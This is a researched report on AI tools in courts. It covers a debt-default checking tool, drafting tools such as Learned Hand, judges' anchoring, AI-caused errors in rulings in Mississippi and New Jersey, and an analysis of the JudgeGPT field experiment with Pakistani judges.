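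Citations help only if people look at them. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) found that chatbot users hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time, yet were mostly satisfied with the answers. The Default Assistant partly avoids this problem by putting the quote below the recommendation, but a reviewer who reads only the quote won't see the surrounding text. The students also used the tool for only one session, and court staff may stop opening the pages after months of mostly correct recommendations.

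### Changing the debtor's name

To test the tool for bias, the researchers replaced the debtors' names in 155 cases with names that people commonly associate with Asian, Black, Hispanic or white men or women. The tool evaluated each case eight times. Its average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between any two groups, and statistical tests ruled out a difference of more than two points.

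This is good evidence that names alone have little effect on the tool's overall accuracy. But the tool could be equally accurate for two groups and still make different kinds of errors. If it missed more defects for one group and raised more false alarms for the other, debtors in the first group would lose money. The researchers also didn't vary addresses or spending patterns, which can be clues to a person's race or income. They did not test whether the students treated the names differently.

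### Why these checks suit AI

The requirements in a debt case are separate, so an error on one need not affect the others. Most require a particular document to contain a particular fact, such as a date, which a reviewer can confirm much faster than they can find it. Researchers can compare each answer with a correct one to measure how often the tool and its users get each requirement right.

Schwartz (2026), a California judge, makes a similar case in *Can AI reduce the work it creates?* She points out that much of default review consists of structured questions, such as whether a document is present and whether the amount matches the notice the defendant received. She wants a court's tool to show which rule it applied and why it did or didn't flag a problem. She also warns that a mistake in a court-wide tool will recur far more consistently than one judge's mistake. For example, if the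 tool always assumed a four-year limit, it would repeat the error on every card with a Delaware clause.

Courts may also find it harder to change a rule once it is built into their software. Several Los Angeles judges are considering a stricter reading of the hearsay rules, which limit the use of statements made outside court as evidence. The tool's designers can edit one requirement without rebuilding the rest, but someone still has to turn the new reading into questions and test them.

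The court does not yet know how the tool performs in daily use. The researchers plan a year-long study there, and Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026) reports that a new grant will support this and related projects for up to three years. The tool only checks requests. The court is testing the use of AI to draft rulings in a separate pilot.

### Questions that a checklist cannot settle

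Some requirements are harder to check than they look. A debt buyer's declaration must come from someone with personal knowledge of the business records. A tool can find the sentence in which the signer claims this knowledge, but it is harder to tell whether an employee of the debt buyer really knows how the original bank kept its accounts. The debt buyer also usually supplies all the evidence in the file. The tool can find contradictions in that evidence, but if the debtor paid years ago and never responded to the lawsuit, the file may not show the payment.

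*Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (2026) describes a system in which a legal expert divides a statute into its elements and decides in advance which ones a program can calculate and which need interpretation. Ordinary software can work out a time limit from two dates. An LLM handles vaguer elements, such as whether a hateful post targets a "section of the population", using legal material that experts have chosen for each one.

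Dividing up the question does not always help. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) argues that terms like "reasonable", "fair" and "unconscionable" cannot be broken down into well-defined factors. In the supermarket case, a tool could check when staff last inspected the freezer, when it was repaired and whether there was a warning sign. The judge or jury would still have to decide whether the supermarket took reasonable care, which it could have done even if it failed one of the checks. They might also have to decide whether to believe the shopper when she says she never dropped a bottle, which no quote from the file can settle.

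## Drafting orders and judgments

The Default Assistant gives a court a list of conditions that a person has confirmed or rejected. Other tools draft the ruling itself, including the facts, the law, the reasons and the result. Whether such a tool helps judges write or decide depends largely on whether they have made up their minds before it produces the draft.

### Deciding first or drafting first

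In the invented supermarket case, the supermarket asks the judge to end the lawsuit without a trial. The judge must refuse if a reasonable jury could find for the shopper. An LLM could help produce the ruling in either of two sequences.

| Step | The judge decides first | The AI drafts first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The judge reads the briefs and the main evidence | A clerk uploads the briefs and the evidence |
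| 2 | The judge decides that the case must go to trial and notes why: the repair record and the email about water by the freezer | The LLM writes a ruling that ends the case, because nobody saw a leak |
| 3 | The LLM turns the notes into a draft | The judge reads the draft |
| 4 | The judge removes any reason that was not in the notes and checks the citations | The judge follows the links and edits the text |
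| 5 | The judge signs | The judge signs, or issues the text as a tentative ruling |

When the judge decides first, the judge fixes the outcome at step 2, before the LLM writes anything. When the LLM drafts first, it chooses the outcome at step 2, though the judge can change it at any time before signing. But from step 3 onwards, the judge needs a reason to depart from a result that already has a page of argument behind it. If the LLM's search missed the email, the draft won't give the judge that reason.

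Deciding first is an incomplete safeguard. If the judge writes only "deny", the LLM must supply the reasons, and the court may publish arguments the judge never weighed. A judge who relied on an AI summary at step 1 may also have decided without knowing about the email.

Drafting a ruling before deciding the case has one safeguard in courts that issue tentative rulings. The shopper's lawyer could read the tentative ruling and point out the missing email before the hearing, as with a shared timeline. A judge who decides first and publishes only the final ruling hears about the mistake too late. The safeguard helps only if the judge is still willing to change the ruling.

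The judges Wu interviewed about drafting all said they decide before drafting. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, uses AI for tasks that include first drafts of orders. That alone doesn't show whether she decides before the draft is written.

### Learned Hand in three courts

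The best-known drafting tool for judges comes from Learned Hand, a company founded in 2024 by Shlomo Klapper, a former federal law clerk. A judge or staff member uploads the papers for a motion. According to the company's announcement of its project with the Los Angeles County Superior Court, the tool then organises the record, researches the law, analyses the issues, drafts a document and checks its citations, with a workflow for each major type of motion. The tool runs on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

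The tool can also use samples of a judge's writing to draft tentative rulings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*. This saves editing, but judges may find a draft in their own style harder to read critically because it sounds like something they have already thought through.

Klapper told the newspaper that a feature called Deep Verify compares every sentence of a draft order with the authority it cites, and that judges can open the source through a link. This should catch many invented or misdescribed cases but, like the links in Merlin's summaries, would do little to reveal an omission.

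| Court | Users | Main uses | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles County Superior Court | Six civil judges and their research attorneys | Research, summaries of motions, help with tentative rulings | About $314,000, running into early 2027 |
| Riverside County Superior Court | Seven civil and probate attorneys | Research memos | $10,000 |
| Michigan Supreme Court | Court staff | Reviewing requests for permission to appeal | Announced in August 2025 |

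The Los Angeles pilot began in February 2026. Court officials told the Los Angeles Times that judges are "required to review and edit the draft" before adopting a tentative ruling. They did not say how thorough this review must be, and a judge could meet the requirement by changing a few words.

The court has given differing accounts of the pilot. Mihalovich and Johnson (2026), in *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk*, quote a spokesperson who said that the tool is being tested on motions judges have already decided, separately from live cases, and that the court is months or years from deploying it. The court's chief executive, David Slayton, told them that the six judges and their attorneys mainly use it for research, summaries and help with tentative rulings. The contract allows the tool to be used on live cases.

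Testing on old motions is safer for the parties. It can show how good the drafts are, but not whether a draft would have changed the judge's mind, because a judge has already ruled.

The Los Angeles contract also includes a plan to test the tool in criminal, family and probate cases. In criminal cases it could cover motions to exclude evidence and requests from convicted people to reopen their cases. Two judges recalled colleagues saying at a lunch that the tool might one day help with petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence as racially biased. One of the two judges said it would draft tentative decisions on whether a petition should go further. Slayton and Klapper denied any plan to do this, though the court confirmed that the contract permits it.

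Riverside's chief executive told Mihalovich and Johnson that the court does not use the tool for tentative rulings. Its attorneys use it to write research memos that help judges reach their decisions. A memo that recommends a result can influence a judge much as a draft ruling does. In emails about possible uses in criminal cases, the court suggested cases with the largest paper records, including death penalty petitions. AI would save the most reading in those cases, but an error could also do the most harm.

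According to a press release by Learned Hand (2025), Michigan's Supreme Court signed its contract after a pilot in which users compared the tool's output with the court's own work from past cases. The release includes no scores from that comparison. The court now uses the tool for civil and criminal applications for permission to appeal. Top courts usually refuse most of these in a sentence or two, so if a summary left out the applicant's best point, no one could tell from the order.

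Mihalovich and Johnson reported that, as of May 2026, the company had published no results from its tests for accuracy and bias. None of the three courts appears to have published an evaluation since. Law360's *Legal AI Co. Clio Acquires Judiciary-Focused Learned Hand* reports that Clio, a legal technology company, has bought Learned Hand. Clio's main customers are law firms, so it now supplies both lawyers and the judges they appear before.

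### Does a draft sway the judge?

Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles County district attorney, accepts AI for repetitive work but objects to letting it generate rulings. He told the Los Angeles Times that a suggested result "greatly influences" a judge who has not yet taken a position. A county judge outside the pilot said anonymously that an AI's tentative decision becomes a reference point even for a judge who rejects it.

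The court answers that research attorneys and law clerks have long summarised, researched and drafted for judges without taking over their role. That is true, but Hochman was describing the effect of a clerk's tentative ruling. The long use of clerks shows only that courts tolerate this influence.

Clerks also differ from a shared tool because a judge can ask a clerk why the draft ignores an argument and, over a year, learn what that clerk tends to miss. Schwartz warns that a shared tool also repeats its mistakes across a whole court. The Los Angeles court has nearly 600 judicial officers.

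Experiments support the worry about anchoring. In the best-known one, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) gave US federal magistrate judges a case about a man who could no longer walk after a delivery truck with faulty brakes hit him. Some judges first had to rule on a motion to dismiss the case on the grounds that it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for that kind of federal lawsuit. The motion was plainly hopeless because the injuries were worth far more, but the low figure still reduced awards. Judges who considered the motion awarded $882,000 on average, 29% less than the $1,249,000 average among those who did not.

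This result fits the anonymous judge's point, since a suggestion can influence people who rightly reject it. In the German experiment with loaded dice, a number unrelated to the case had a similar effect.

Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied real sentences in Maryland, where officials fill in a worksheet to calculate a recommended sentence that the judge is free to ignore. About a tenth of the recommendations contained calculation errors. For drug offences, the errors moved sentences, but only about half as much as the usual match between recommendations and sentences would suggest. For property offences, the researchers found no effect, perhaps because judges see so many of them. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, counts this study as evidence of anchoring.

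The Maryland study is the closer comparison with AI drafting, because judges received an official-looking recommendation that was sometimes wrong. It suggests that a wrong draft would do less harm in routine matters than in unusual ones, where the judge has less experience to check it against.

But both studies measured numbers, such as dollars or months in prison. Most rulings on motions are a choice between granting and refusing, and a draft ruling, unlike a bare number, contains arguments that a judge can examine. Examining them might weaken the draft's influence, or strengthen it if the arguments are good and the draft omits the facts against them.

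No published experiment appears to have tested how AI-drafted rulings influence judges' decisions. The trial with judges in Pakistan covered drafting, but only as one use of a general assistant. A direct test would give a large group of judges the same motion. Some would also receive a draft granting it, others a draft denying it, and the rest no draft. The difference between the first two groups' rates of granting the motion would measure how much the drafts influenced them.

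Judges' own reports are a poor measure of whether AI influenced them. The Superior Court of Québec's *AI Pilot Project* (2026) surveyed the 22 judges who tried its AI tools, and 19 responded. None said that AI had influenced a decision, and 84% said the tools had preserved their professional autonomy. These answers suggest that the judges did not deliberately rely on AI, but people are often unaware of an anchor's effect on them. In the truck experiment, a hopeless motion cost the injured man hundreds of thousands of dollars, but few of the judges would have said that it had.

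### A judge's ruling next to an AI draft

Judge Rodriguez avoided the problem in his Texas voting case by having AI draft findings only after his chambers had published the real ones. He also kept his ruling out of the files he gave the system, so it could not copy his answer.

His first prompt asked for a full opinion on one claim, that a ban on some paid canvassing in the presence of mail-in ballots violated free speech. *Judging AI* reports that the LLM wrote 12 pages, only two or three of them relevant. It discussed other parts of the election law and organisations that were no longer in the case. It addressed whether the plaintiffs had the right to bring this claim by listing general ways organisations can show harm, but did not say which organisations had shown it here.

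The second prompt asked only for findings of fact, named the plaintiffs and defendants, and listed the topics to cover. This time the LLM wrote ten pages, which Rodriguez called impressive. They included specific, accurate examples from the testimony. For instance, one group had cancelled candidate forums, and a state official could not say how close a canvasser had to be for an interaction to count as "in-person".

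Much of the improvement came from Judge Rodriguez, who acknowledges that he had to build judgments and assumptions into the prompt. He asked for conclusions "showing how Section 7.04 has limited" the plaintiffs' speech and for examples of people who found the law confusing. The published wording includes no request for evidence that canvassing had continued as before. That is reasonable for a judge who has already struck the ban down and wants the findings written up. If he had used the same prompt before deciding, it would have assumed the answer to the main factual dispute.

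Bloomberg Government reports that Rodriguez's own findings of fact and conclusions of law ran to 130 pages. He told the outlet that AI could have cut the time to an answer from ten months to two, but the two months are his estimate. The successful draft covered the facts on one provision in ten pages, contained no legal conclusions and benefited from what he had learned by writing the full ruling. *Judging AI* also doesn't report how many errors or missing facts the draft had, so the time needed to make it publishable is unknown. Newer models would probably need less guidance.

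In February 2026, Judge Edith Jones of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas and Mississippi, questioned in a footnote whether Judge Rodriguez had used AI to decide the case. Zeller, in *5th Circuit Footnote Insinuates Dist. Court Judge Rodriguez Improperly Used AI*, points out that the article she cited does not support that suspicion. In the article, Rodriguez says plainly that he ran the test after publishing his ruling.

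### Schlegel's working order

Judge Scott Schlegel, who compares AI to a first-year clerk, has turned the principle of deciding first into a procedure. Schlegel (2025), in *AI in Chambers*, sets out ten phases. The first eight deal with the case itself:

1. The judge reads the briefs and the record, does some legal research and settles the direction of the analysis, without AI.
2. AI writes a neutral bench memo with each side's arguments, a timeline and the disputed facts, but no conclusions.
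3. The judge tests how well the AI has understood the case, for example by asking for the strongest argument for the lower court's ruling and then for the best reply.
4. Chambers record the AI's mistakes, including any facts that the record does not support.
5. Once the judges have taken a position, AI writes a draft. The sample prompt states the result and leaves a blank for the reasons.
6. AI revises the draft to match the style of earlier rulings.
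7. AI looks for doubtful citations, overstatements and gaps in the logic.
8. People check every citation and every statement of fact against its source.

The last two phases are a monthly review and a library of useful prompts.

The blank in phase 5 may be the most useful detail in the guide. To fill it in, a judge must know why one side wins, and can later compare the draft with those reasons. A prompt that said only "draft an order denying the motion" would let the LLM choose the reasons. Phase 8 matters because an LLM that missed the point of a case while drafting may miss it again when it reviews the draft.

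Under this procedure, the judge settles a direction in phase 1 but takes a firm position only in phase 5, after reading the AI's memo and its arguments for both sides. A memo can be neutral in tone and still give one side's evidence more space. If the judge's view changes between the two phases, the reason may be a good argument the AI found or something the memo left out.

Writing down a provisional view in phase 1 would at least make the change visible. In *Invisible Judgments*, Dominguez Braswell (2026), the Colorado judge who uses AI to prepare explanations for litigants, similarly proposes systems that record a judge's first instinct and show it again later. She also suggests that the system prompt the judge to frame the issue before it offers its own framing. She concedes that such a record could reinforce a first instinct instead of helping the judge test it, and that designers would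 have to check whether it works.

Schlegel wrote the guide for an appeal court, which usually gets cases after other courts have settled the facts. He says trial judges could adapt it for routine motions with few documents, but he warns against relying on general commercial tools for large records. The supermarket's file, with its few hundred emails, might be too large for them.

### Rulings that nobody checked

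The errors that have caused judges the most trouble so far were much cruder than anchoring. On July 20, 2025, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. According to Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, his order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and two defendants whom nobody had sued. Senator Chuck Grassley (2025) wrote in a letter to the judge that the order also misquoted the law and relied on declarations from four people who appear nowhere in the case.

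Stieber (2026), in *Appeals Court Allows Mississippi Ban On DEI, Removes Judge Over AI Use*, reports that Wingate explained that a law clerk had used AI to help draft the order and that the court had issued a draft that had not "gone through the standard review process". A reviewer would only have had to compare the parties in the order with those in the complaint to see that something was wrong.

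Wingate then replaced the order, but the corrected version still cited a court decision that does not exist. He incorporated that version into a longer-lasting injunction in August 2025, and the false citation came to light only at the appeal hearing a year later, according to the appeal ruling quoted in Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026). Whoever corrected the order evidently did not look up every remaining citation. Once a document turns out to contain invented material, everything else in it needs to be checked again before anyone relies on it.

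On October 22, 2026, the Fifth Circuit threw out the injunction and ordered a different judge to take over the case, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026). AI was only part of the reason. The appeals judges also found that Wingate had failed to apply the legal test the Supreme Court requires for this kind of challenge.

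Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew a June 2025 ruling in a securities case after a lawyer pointed out errors in it. He told Grassley that a law student working as an intern had used generative AI, and he attributed the draft's release to human error. This draft, too, was released before anyone had properly checked its authorities.

Neals responded by banning his staff from using AI for research and drafting. But he also said the student's law school already prohibited AI in internships, so a ban had just failed. Requiring someone to look up every citation before publication would work whether or not the drafter admits to using AI, and it would also catch human mistakes.

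False citations can also enter a ruling through the parties' submissions. Saxena (2026) reports in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* that in March 2026 a California appeal court criticised the trial judge in *Campos v. Munoz* for signing an order without checking citations the parties had submitted. A San Diego judge told a conference that the decision puts judges on notice that they can be disciplined for signing AI-generated work without checking it.

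The judge's own check failed in that case. Judges have long saved time by signing proposed orders written by lawyers. This was never entirely safe, but they could usually assume that the cases cited in an order existed. A court that forbids its staff to use AI can still make this error if its judges sign lawyers' proposed orders without checking the citations.

These rulings attracted attention because their errors were easy to prove. If a judge adopted a draft with only genuine citations but a result the judge would not have reached alone, no one could discover this by checking the citations.

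### When a ruling won't write

Some American judges say that an opinion "won't write" when they change their minds about a result while trying to explain it. If writing reasons tests a conclusion in this way, having AI write them could remove the test, even when the judge decides the outcome first.

Suppose the supermarket judge leans towards ending the case and starts to write, "There is no evidence that the freezer was leaking." The judge then has to deal with the email that reports water by the freezer two days before the fall, finds no good way to do so, and sends the case to trial. An LLM told to draft an order ending the case would probably write that an email from two days earlier does not establish where the water came from on the day of the fall. This sounds reasonable, and the judge might accept it without noticing that a jury could reasonably disagree.

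A human clerk in the same position can tell the judge that they can't write sound reasons for the ruling. Judges who leave first drafts to clerks therefore keep some of the test that writing provides, although they no longer do the writing themselves. An LLM can also point out the problem, but the judge may have to ask whether the ruling can be justified, and asking for a draft that supports one result is almost the opposite request. Schlegel's third phase helps because it makes the LLM argue both sides before anyone asks it for a draft.

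In the Mississippi case, Wingate maintained that the invented claims had no bearing on his reasoning, according to the appeal ruling quoted in Legal 500's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026). The appeal judges objected that he never explained why he had included them, or why the order should stand without them. Removing the false facts and keeping the result treats the stated reasons as if they played no part in the decision. Rewriting the order from the real evidence would have required him to check whether that evidence was enough.

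The argument rests mostly on judges' accounts of their own work, and judges presumably remember the opinions that changed their minds better than the many that did not. Writing can also entrench a view, because people who have spent a week defending a conclusion may be reluctant to abandon it. A judge who asks an LLM for the three strongest objections to a ruling might test it more severely than one who writes alone. Many orders, such as one that gives a party two more weeks to file a document, contain almost no reasoning to test.

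So the argument for judges writing by hand is strongest when the result is in real doubt, and even then it doesn't apply to the whole document. An LLM could write up the history of the lawsuit and the undisputed facts for the judge to check, while the judge writes the paragraph explaining why the losing side's best point fails. In the supermarket case, that paragraph would be about the email.

Drafting is also how clerks and young lawyers learn to spot a bad argument. Duane Morris' *AI Drafting And Junior Lawyer Training* (2026) reports that in September 2026, after apparent AI errors in a brief, the federal judge Arun Subramanian warned that over-reliance on AI may stunt young lawyers' development. He suggested that firms have people write the first draft. The early adopters whom the NCSC interviewed also worried about lost skills. The loss would affect courts later than law firms, when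 clerks who had rarely drafted a ruling became responsible for checking the AI's drafts.

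## A general AI assistant for trial judges: the experiment in Pakistan

JudgeGPT is a chatbot for trial judges in Pakistan. Unlike the Default Assistant, which checks debt cases, and Learned Hand's tool, which drafts rulings, it takes any request a judge types. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) describe how they built it with the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains the country's judges, and tested it on 1,559 judges, about half of Pakistan's trial judiciary. Their test is the first large field experiment on generative AI in a national court system.

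Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 30 in England and Wales, and its trial courts had almost 1.9 million pending cases in 2024. Mehmood says in Telkom University's *pakistani judges give their verdict on judgegpt* (2026) that some judges had already used commercial chatbots, which often invented Pakistani cases.

### How JudgeGPT answers

JudgeGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, which are now old. It uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to search 128,292 Pakistani judgments and 943 statutes, cut into passages of about two pages. For each question, the model receives the ten passages that best match the system's search terms, and its answer has footnotes that link to them. Because the search relies on keywords, it can miss a ruling that makes the same point in different words.

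Hidden instructions tell the model to help a judge with "all of his/her work", including research, summaries, drafting and translation, and to cite only the cases it receives. The published text of these instructions does not tell it to decline when a judge asks who should win.

### Two lotteries

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in judicial work |
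| Generic training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law in general |

The targeted course had six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks. Judges practised research, summarising and drafting, and learned to check citations. Ash taught both courses, so a difference between the groups can't be due to different lecturers. However, the people who built the tool and taught its use also evaluated it.

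The researchers assigned judges to these groups through two lotteries, according to *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of experiments. In February 2024, they randomly chose 487 of 979 judges for immediate training and told the other 492 to wait until September. News of the tool spread, and more judges asked to join. In October, the researchers held a second lottery among 580 newcomers, assigning 218 to targeted training, 180 to generic training and 182 to the control group. A registry document from April 2024 describes a plan to mix 205 newcomers with the waiting judges and divide them again, but the researchers apparently never did so, since all 492 waiting judges took the course in September.

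A second lottery was reasonable, because adding the newcomers to the waiting group would have spoiled the first one. But every judge in the control and generic groups came from the second lottery, while 979 of the 1,197 judges with targeted training came from the first. Before training, the later recruits reported lighter workloads and less confidence in their legal research. The main analysis adjusts for province, age and several other traits, but not for whatever made some judges sign up months before others.

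This affects at least one result. After the courses, 55% of control judges said they used some generative AI at least once or twice a week. Targeted training appeared to raise that share by 13 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3 to 23; the intervals in this section are calculated from the paper's standard errors). Among judges from the second lottery alone, the increase was 8 points (−5 to 21), and generic training produced almost the same increase. This fairer comparison therefore does not show that targeted training made judges use AI more in general.

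Targeted training had a much clearer effect on the use of JudgeGPT. After 40 weeks, judges with targeted training had, on average, logged in nearly 60 times and sent more than 200 prompts, compared with about 20 logins and fewer than 50 prompts for those with generic training. Some of the extra prompts came from assignments in the targeted course that required AI. But the gap kept widening long after the three-week course ended, and differences between early and late recruits could hardly explain a fourfold gap in prompts.

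Most judges did not keep using JudgeGPT. Of its 1,531 accounts, 692 were active in March 2025 and 234 in May 2026. Perhaps many judges had moved to newer commercial chatbots, but the paper has no data on this.

### What judges asked for

By May 2026, users had started about 135,000 conversations with JudgeGPT. Mehmood and colleagues used an LLM to label the tasks in each conversation and the judge's main intention. They gave the LLM only the judges' messages. The percentages below are averages across 805 judges.

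| Task | Share of a judge's conversations | Example from the logs, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| General legal question | 40% | Must a plaintiff come in person to file a family suit? |
| Improving text | 17% | Fix the grammar in this ruling |
| Writing new text | 15% | Rewrite an order in light of a 2023 Peshawar judgment |
| Finding sources | 12% | Find a judgment about property whose location is disputed |
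| Help deciding a case | 8% | Two brothers dispute who owns a business; what should happen to the case? |
| Summarising a document or answering questions about it | 4% | Summarise this High Court order |
| Critique, translation, personal and other | 5% | How can I become Chief Justice? |

About half of the conversations were therefore some kind of legal research. Several of the American early adopters had stopped using AI for legal research because checking the answers took too long. The paper does not report how often judges opened JudgeGPT's footnotes to check its answers.

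The second label is closer to the question of who decides. The LLM had to choose one intention for each conversation:

| Intention | Average share | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking information | 55% | A question about the law without the facts of a case |
| Substantive AI delegation | 18% | The facts of a case, with a request to decide it, supply reasons or write the ruling, and little or no guidance from the judge |
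| Task specified by the judge | 17% | Text to write or correct when the judge has already settled the substance |
| Seeking feedback | 4% | The judge's own draft or reasoning, for comment |
| Unclear | 2% | Messages too short or confused to classify |

In one request classed as substantive delegation, a judge asked whether an accused man was entitled to bail in a smuggling case after the investigating officer had inserted the man's name. Such requests made up at least one in eight conversations for half of the 805 judges. Yet Pakistan's Supreme Court has said that AI is no substitute for a judge's decision-making, as 24NewsHD's *Artificial intelligence can’t substitute judge’s decision-making* reports.

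The LLM counted about a fifth of conversations as delegation, but help deciding a case accounted for only 8%, so many of the other delegated requests were probably for reasons or a draft. If a judge had already made up her mind about the smuggling case but typed only the facts and "write a bail order", the LLM would still count the request as delegation. Some requests may also have been homework, or tests of the tool on cases the judges had already closed.

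In other ways the figure is too low. The classification instructions give "The defendant is acquitted. Draft the order." as an example of a task for which the judge has done all the intellectual work. But this judge has given only the result, so JudgeGPT must find the reasons, as it would for the supermarket judge who writes only "deny". A general question can also settle a case. The judge in the smuggling case could ask, without mentioning the accused, "Can a suspect get bail if the investigating officer added his name later?" The LLM would class this as seeking information, although the answer might decide whether the accused gets bail.

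The logs also cover only the conversations, so they don't show whether a judge granted bail because JudgeGPT recommended it, ignored the answer or had already reached the same view. The paper reports checking its measure of writing quality against human readers, but doesn't report doing so for the labels. The figure is useful evidence of how often judges asked for substantive help, but it can't show how many cases JudgeGPT effectively decided.

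### What training changed

Compared with generic training, targeted training increased the share of requests for editing and summarising and reduced the share of general legal questions. The course had recommended editing and summarising as valuable, low-risk uses, and had warned that an LLM is especially likely to hallucinate when a question isn't tied to a specific law or precedent. Trained judges were also more likely to state what they wanted and have JudgeGPT write it. The paper does not describe a matching fall in substantive delegation.

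These are changes in the share of prompts, and judges with targeted training sent more than four times as many prompts as those with generic training. Suppose, with invented percentages, that general questions make up 60% of the 50 prompts from a judge with generic training and 40% of the 200 from a judge with targeted training. The first judge asks 30 such questions and the second asks 80. Targeted training would have made the average prompt safer but created more chances for a hallucination to end up in a ruling. Likewise, if a fifth of the prompts in each group involved delegation, the judge with targeted training would have delegated 40 times and the other judge ten.

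The comparison of what judges asked for is also weaker than the comparison of how much they used the tool, because it includes only judges who used it. The generic group wrote few prompts, and its active users may have been unusual. Still, the shift in requests matches what the course taught so closely that training is the most likely explanation.

### Did courts resolve more cases?

Because court records count resolved cases by district rather than by judge, the researchers compared districts by the share of their judges who had received targeted training in March 2024. In the median district, 20% of judges had this training. The researchers estimate that such a district resolved 1,848 more cases that year than it would have with no trained judges, with a confidence interval of about 1,600 to 2,100. The increase equals 6.3% of the average district's total.

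The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports that most of the gains disappear without the right training. This fairly describes how much judges used JudgeGPT, but the study has no estimate of resolved cases for the generic group, because those judges got access in February 2025 and the court data end in December 2024.

The estimate for targeted training is less certain than its narrow interval suggests. The lottery determined which volunteers went first, but not how many judges in each district volunteered. A district with many keen judges would tend to have more trained judges, and it might have sped up even without JudgeGPT. The analysis adjusts for the number of judges, vacancies and lasting differences between districts, but not for the number of volunteers.

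Resolved cases across Pakistan rose by half, from 3.3 million in 2023 to almost 5 million in 2024. The analysis removes the average increase, but if large districts added more cases than small ones and also had more trained judges, JudgeGPT's estimated effect could include some of that difference. The paper's summary statistics also list a maximum of 48 for the "share" of trained judges, although a share can't exceed 1. This may be a mistake in the table, but if those values went into the analysis, a few districts could account for much of the result.

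The size of the effect is hard to believe too. An average district has about 20 judges. If four of them were trained, 1,848 extra cases would mean about 460 for each trained judge, a third more than they would normally resolve in a year. Over roughly the same period, the average trained judge sent a little more than 200 prompts, so each prompt would have to lead to about two extra resolved cases. A judge can reuse a good template in many cases, but judges used the tool mostly to ask about the law.

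An alternative analysis using the logarithm of the number of trained judges still gave a positive estimate, but its confidence interval just included zero. JudgeGPT may well have helped courts resolve more cases, but the 6.3% estimate is too uncertain for another country to base its plans on.

### What "no drop in quality" can show

The researchers found no clear decline in quality, but they had no way of knowing which side should have won any of the cases. They relied on indirect measures:

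| Measure | Change with targeted training (95% interval) | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, with 20% of judges trained | −0.17 (−0.36 to 0.02) | A wrong ruling that nobody appeals |
| How often an LLM preferred a judge's later rulings to earlier ones | +17 percentage points (0 to 34) | Evidence that the ruling leaves out |
| References to laws and cases per ruling | −2.9 (−8.9 to 3.1) | Whether the cases exist and support the point |

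Appeals are a poor way to detect small increases in errors. Suppose trained judges handled a fifth of the district's cases, JudgeGPT caused them to get one more case in a hundred wrong, and one in ten of those errors led to an appeal. This would add only 0.2 appeals per 1,000 cases, on top of an average of about 19. A small change in the mix of cases could hide that increase, for instance if the extra resolved cases were easy ones that losers rarely appeal. The appeals measured go to another judge in the same court, and the researchers do not yet know how higher courts will rule.

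In the second measure, an LLM compares rulings for clarity, presentation of facts and legal reasoning. Two Pakistani lawyers checked 90 of the comparisons. Excluding ties, they agreed with the LLM 71% of the time and with each other 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But the LLM and the lawyers were all comparing finished rulings, so in the supermarket case, a polished ruling that never mentions the email about water by the freezer could easily beat a clumsy one that does.

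The choice of rulings is another weakness. According to the trial's May 2024 entry in the AEA RCT Registry, the academy would supply a random sample of 50 judgments from before its training and 50 from after. Because trial court judgments are not systematically available in digital form, the researchers instead used rulings that judges submitted as coursework. A judge taking a course on AI might well submit her best work. This part of the analysis also includes only 259 judges.

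The finding of "no significant decline" in references to laws and cases doesn't rule out a large decline. Control judges averaged 7.4 references per ruling, and the interval for the change runs from losing all of them to gaining three. More references wouldn't necessarily be better, since invented cases also count. The paper also found no clear change in biased language about gender or religion, but a judge can treat women unfairly without using biased language.

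These measures would probably have revealed a large rise in appeals or a sharp drop in writing quality. They cannot show whether AI leads to erroneous judgments, a risk that the barrister Salahuddin Ahmed warned of in October 2026, according to Geo News' *AI use in judicial rulings can lead to erroneous judgments* (2026). Lawyers could test this by re-examining a random sample of complete case files without knowing which judges had JudgeGPT, much as the law students in Los Angeles established correct answers for debt cases.

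### What it cost

JudgeGPT cost an average of $2,371 a month to run, or about $6 per active user. The claim that it saves $38.50 for every dollar spent is much less certain. It assumes that eight judges with JudgeGPT can do the work of ten without it, which depends on the doubtful estimate of resolved cases. Pakistan did not cut any judges' posts as part of the trial, so the saving is hypothetical. The calculation also counts only computing costs, leaving out the staff who built and maintained the tool and the training that the study describes as essential.

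### Courts with clerks, and newer models

Pakistani trial judges have little help with research or drafting, so a chatbot can take over work they would otherwise do themselves. A US federal judge with two or three clerks would probably save less time. A court with a small backlog may also have few cases it could decide sooner, because writing an order in ten minutes instead of an hour doesn't let a witness testify any earlier. Such a court might get better-written rulings or shorter working days without resolving more cases.

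The Decoder suggests that the gains in Pakistan are a minimum, because newer models write better and hallucinate less. A better model should help with legal research, the most common use. But judges without a special court tool can use better models too, and more than half of the control group already used generative AI every week. The advantage of a system like JudgeGPT over the tools judges find for themselves could therefore shrink even as both improve.

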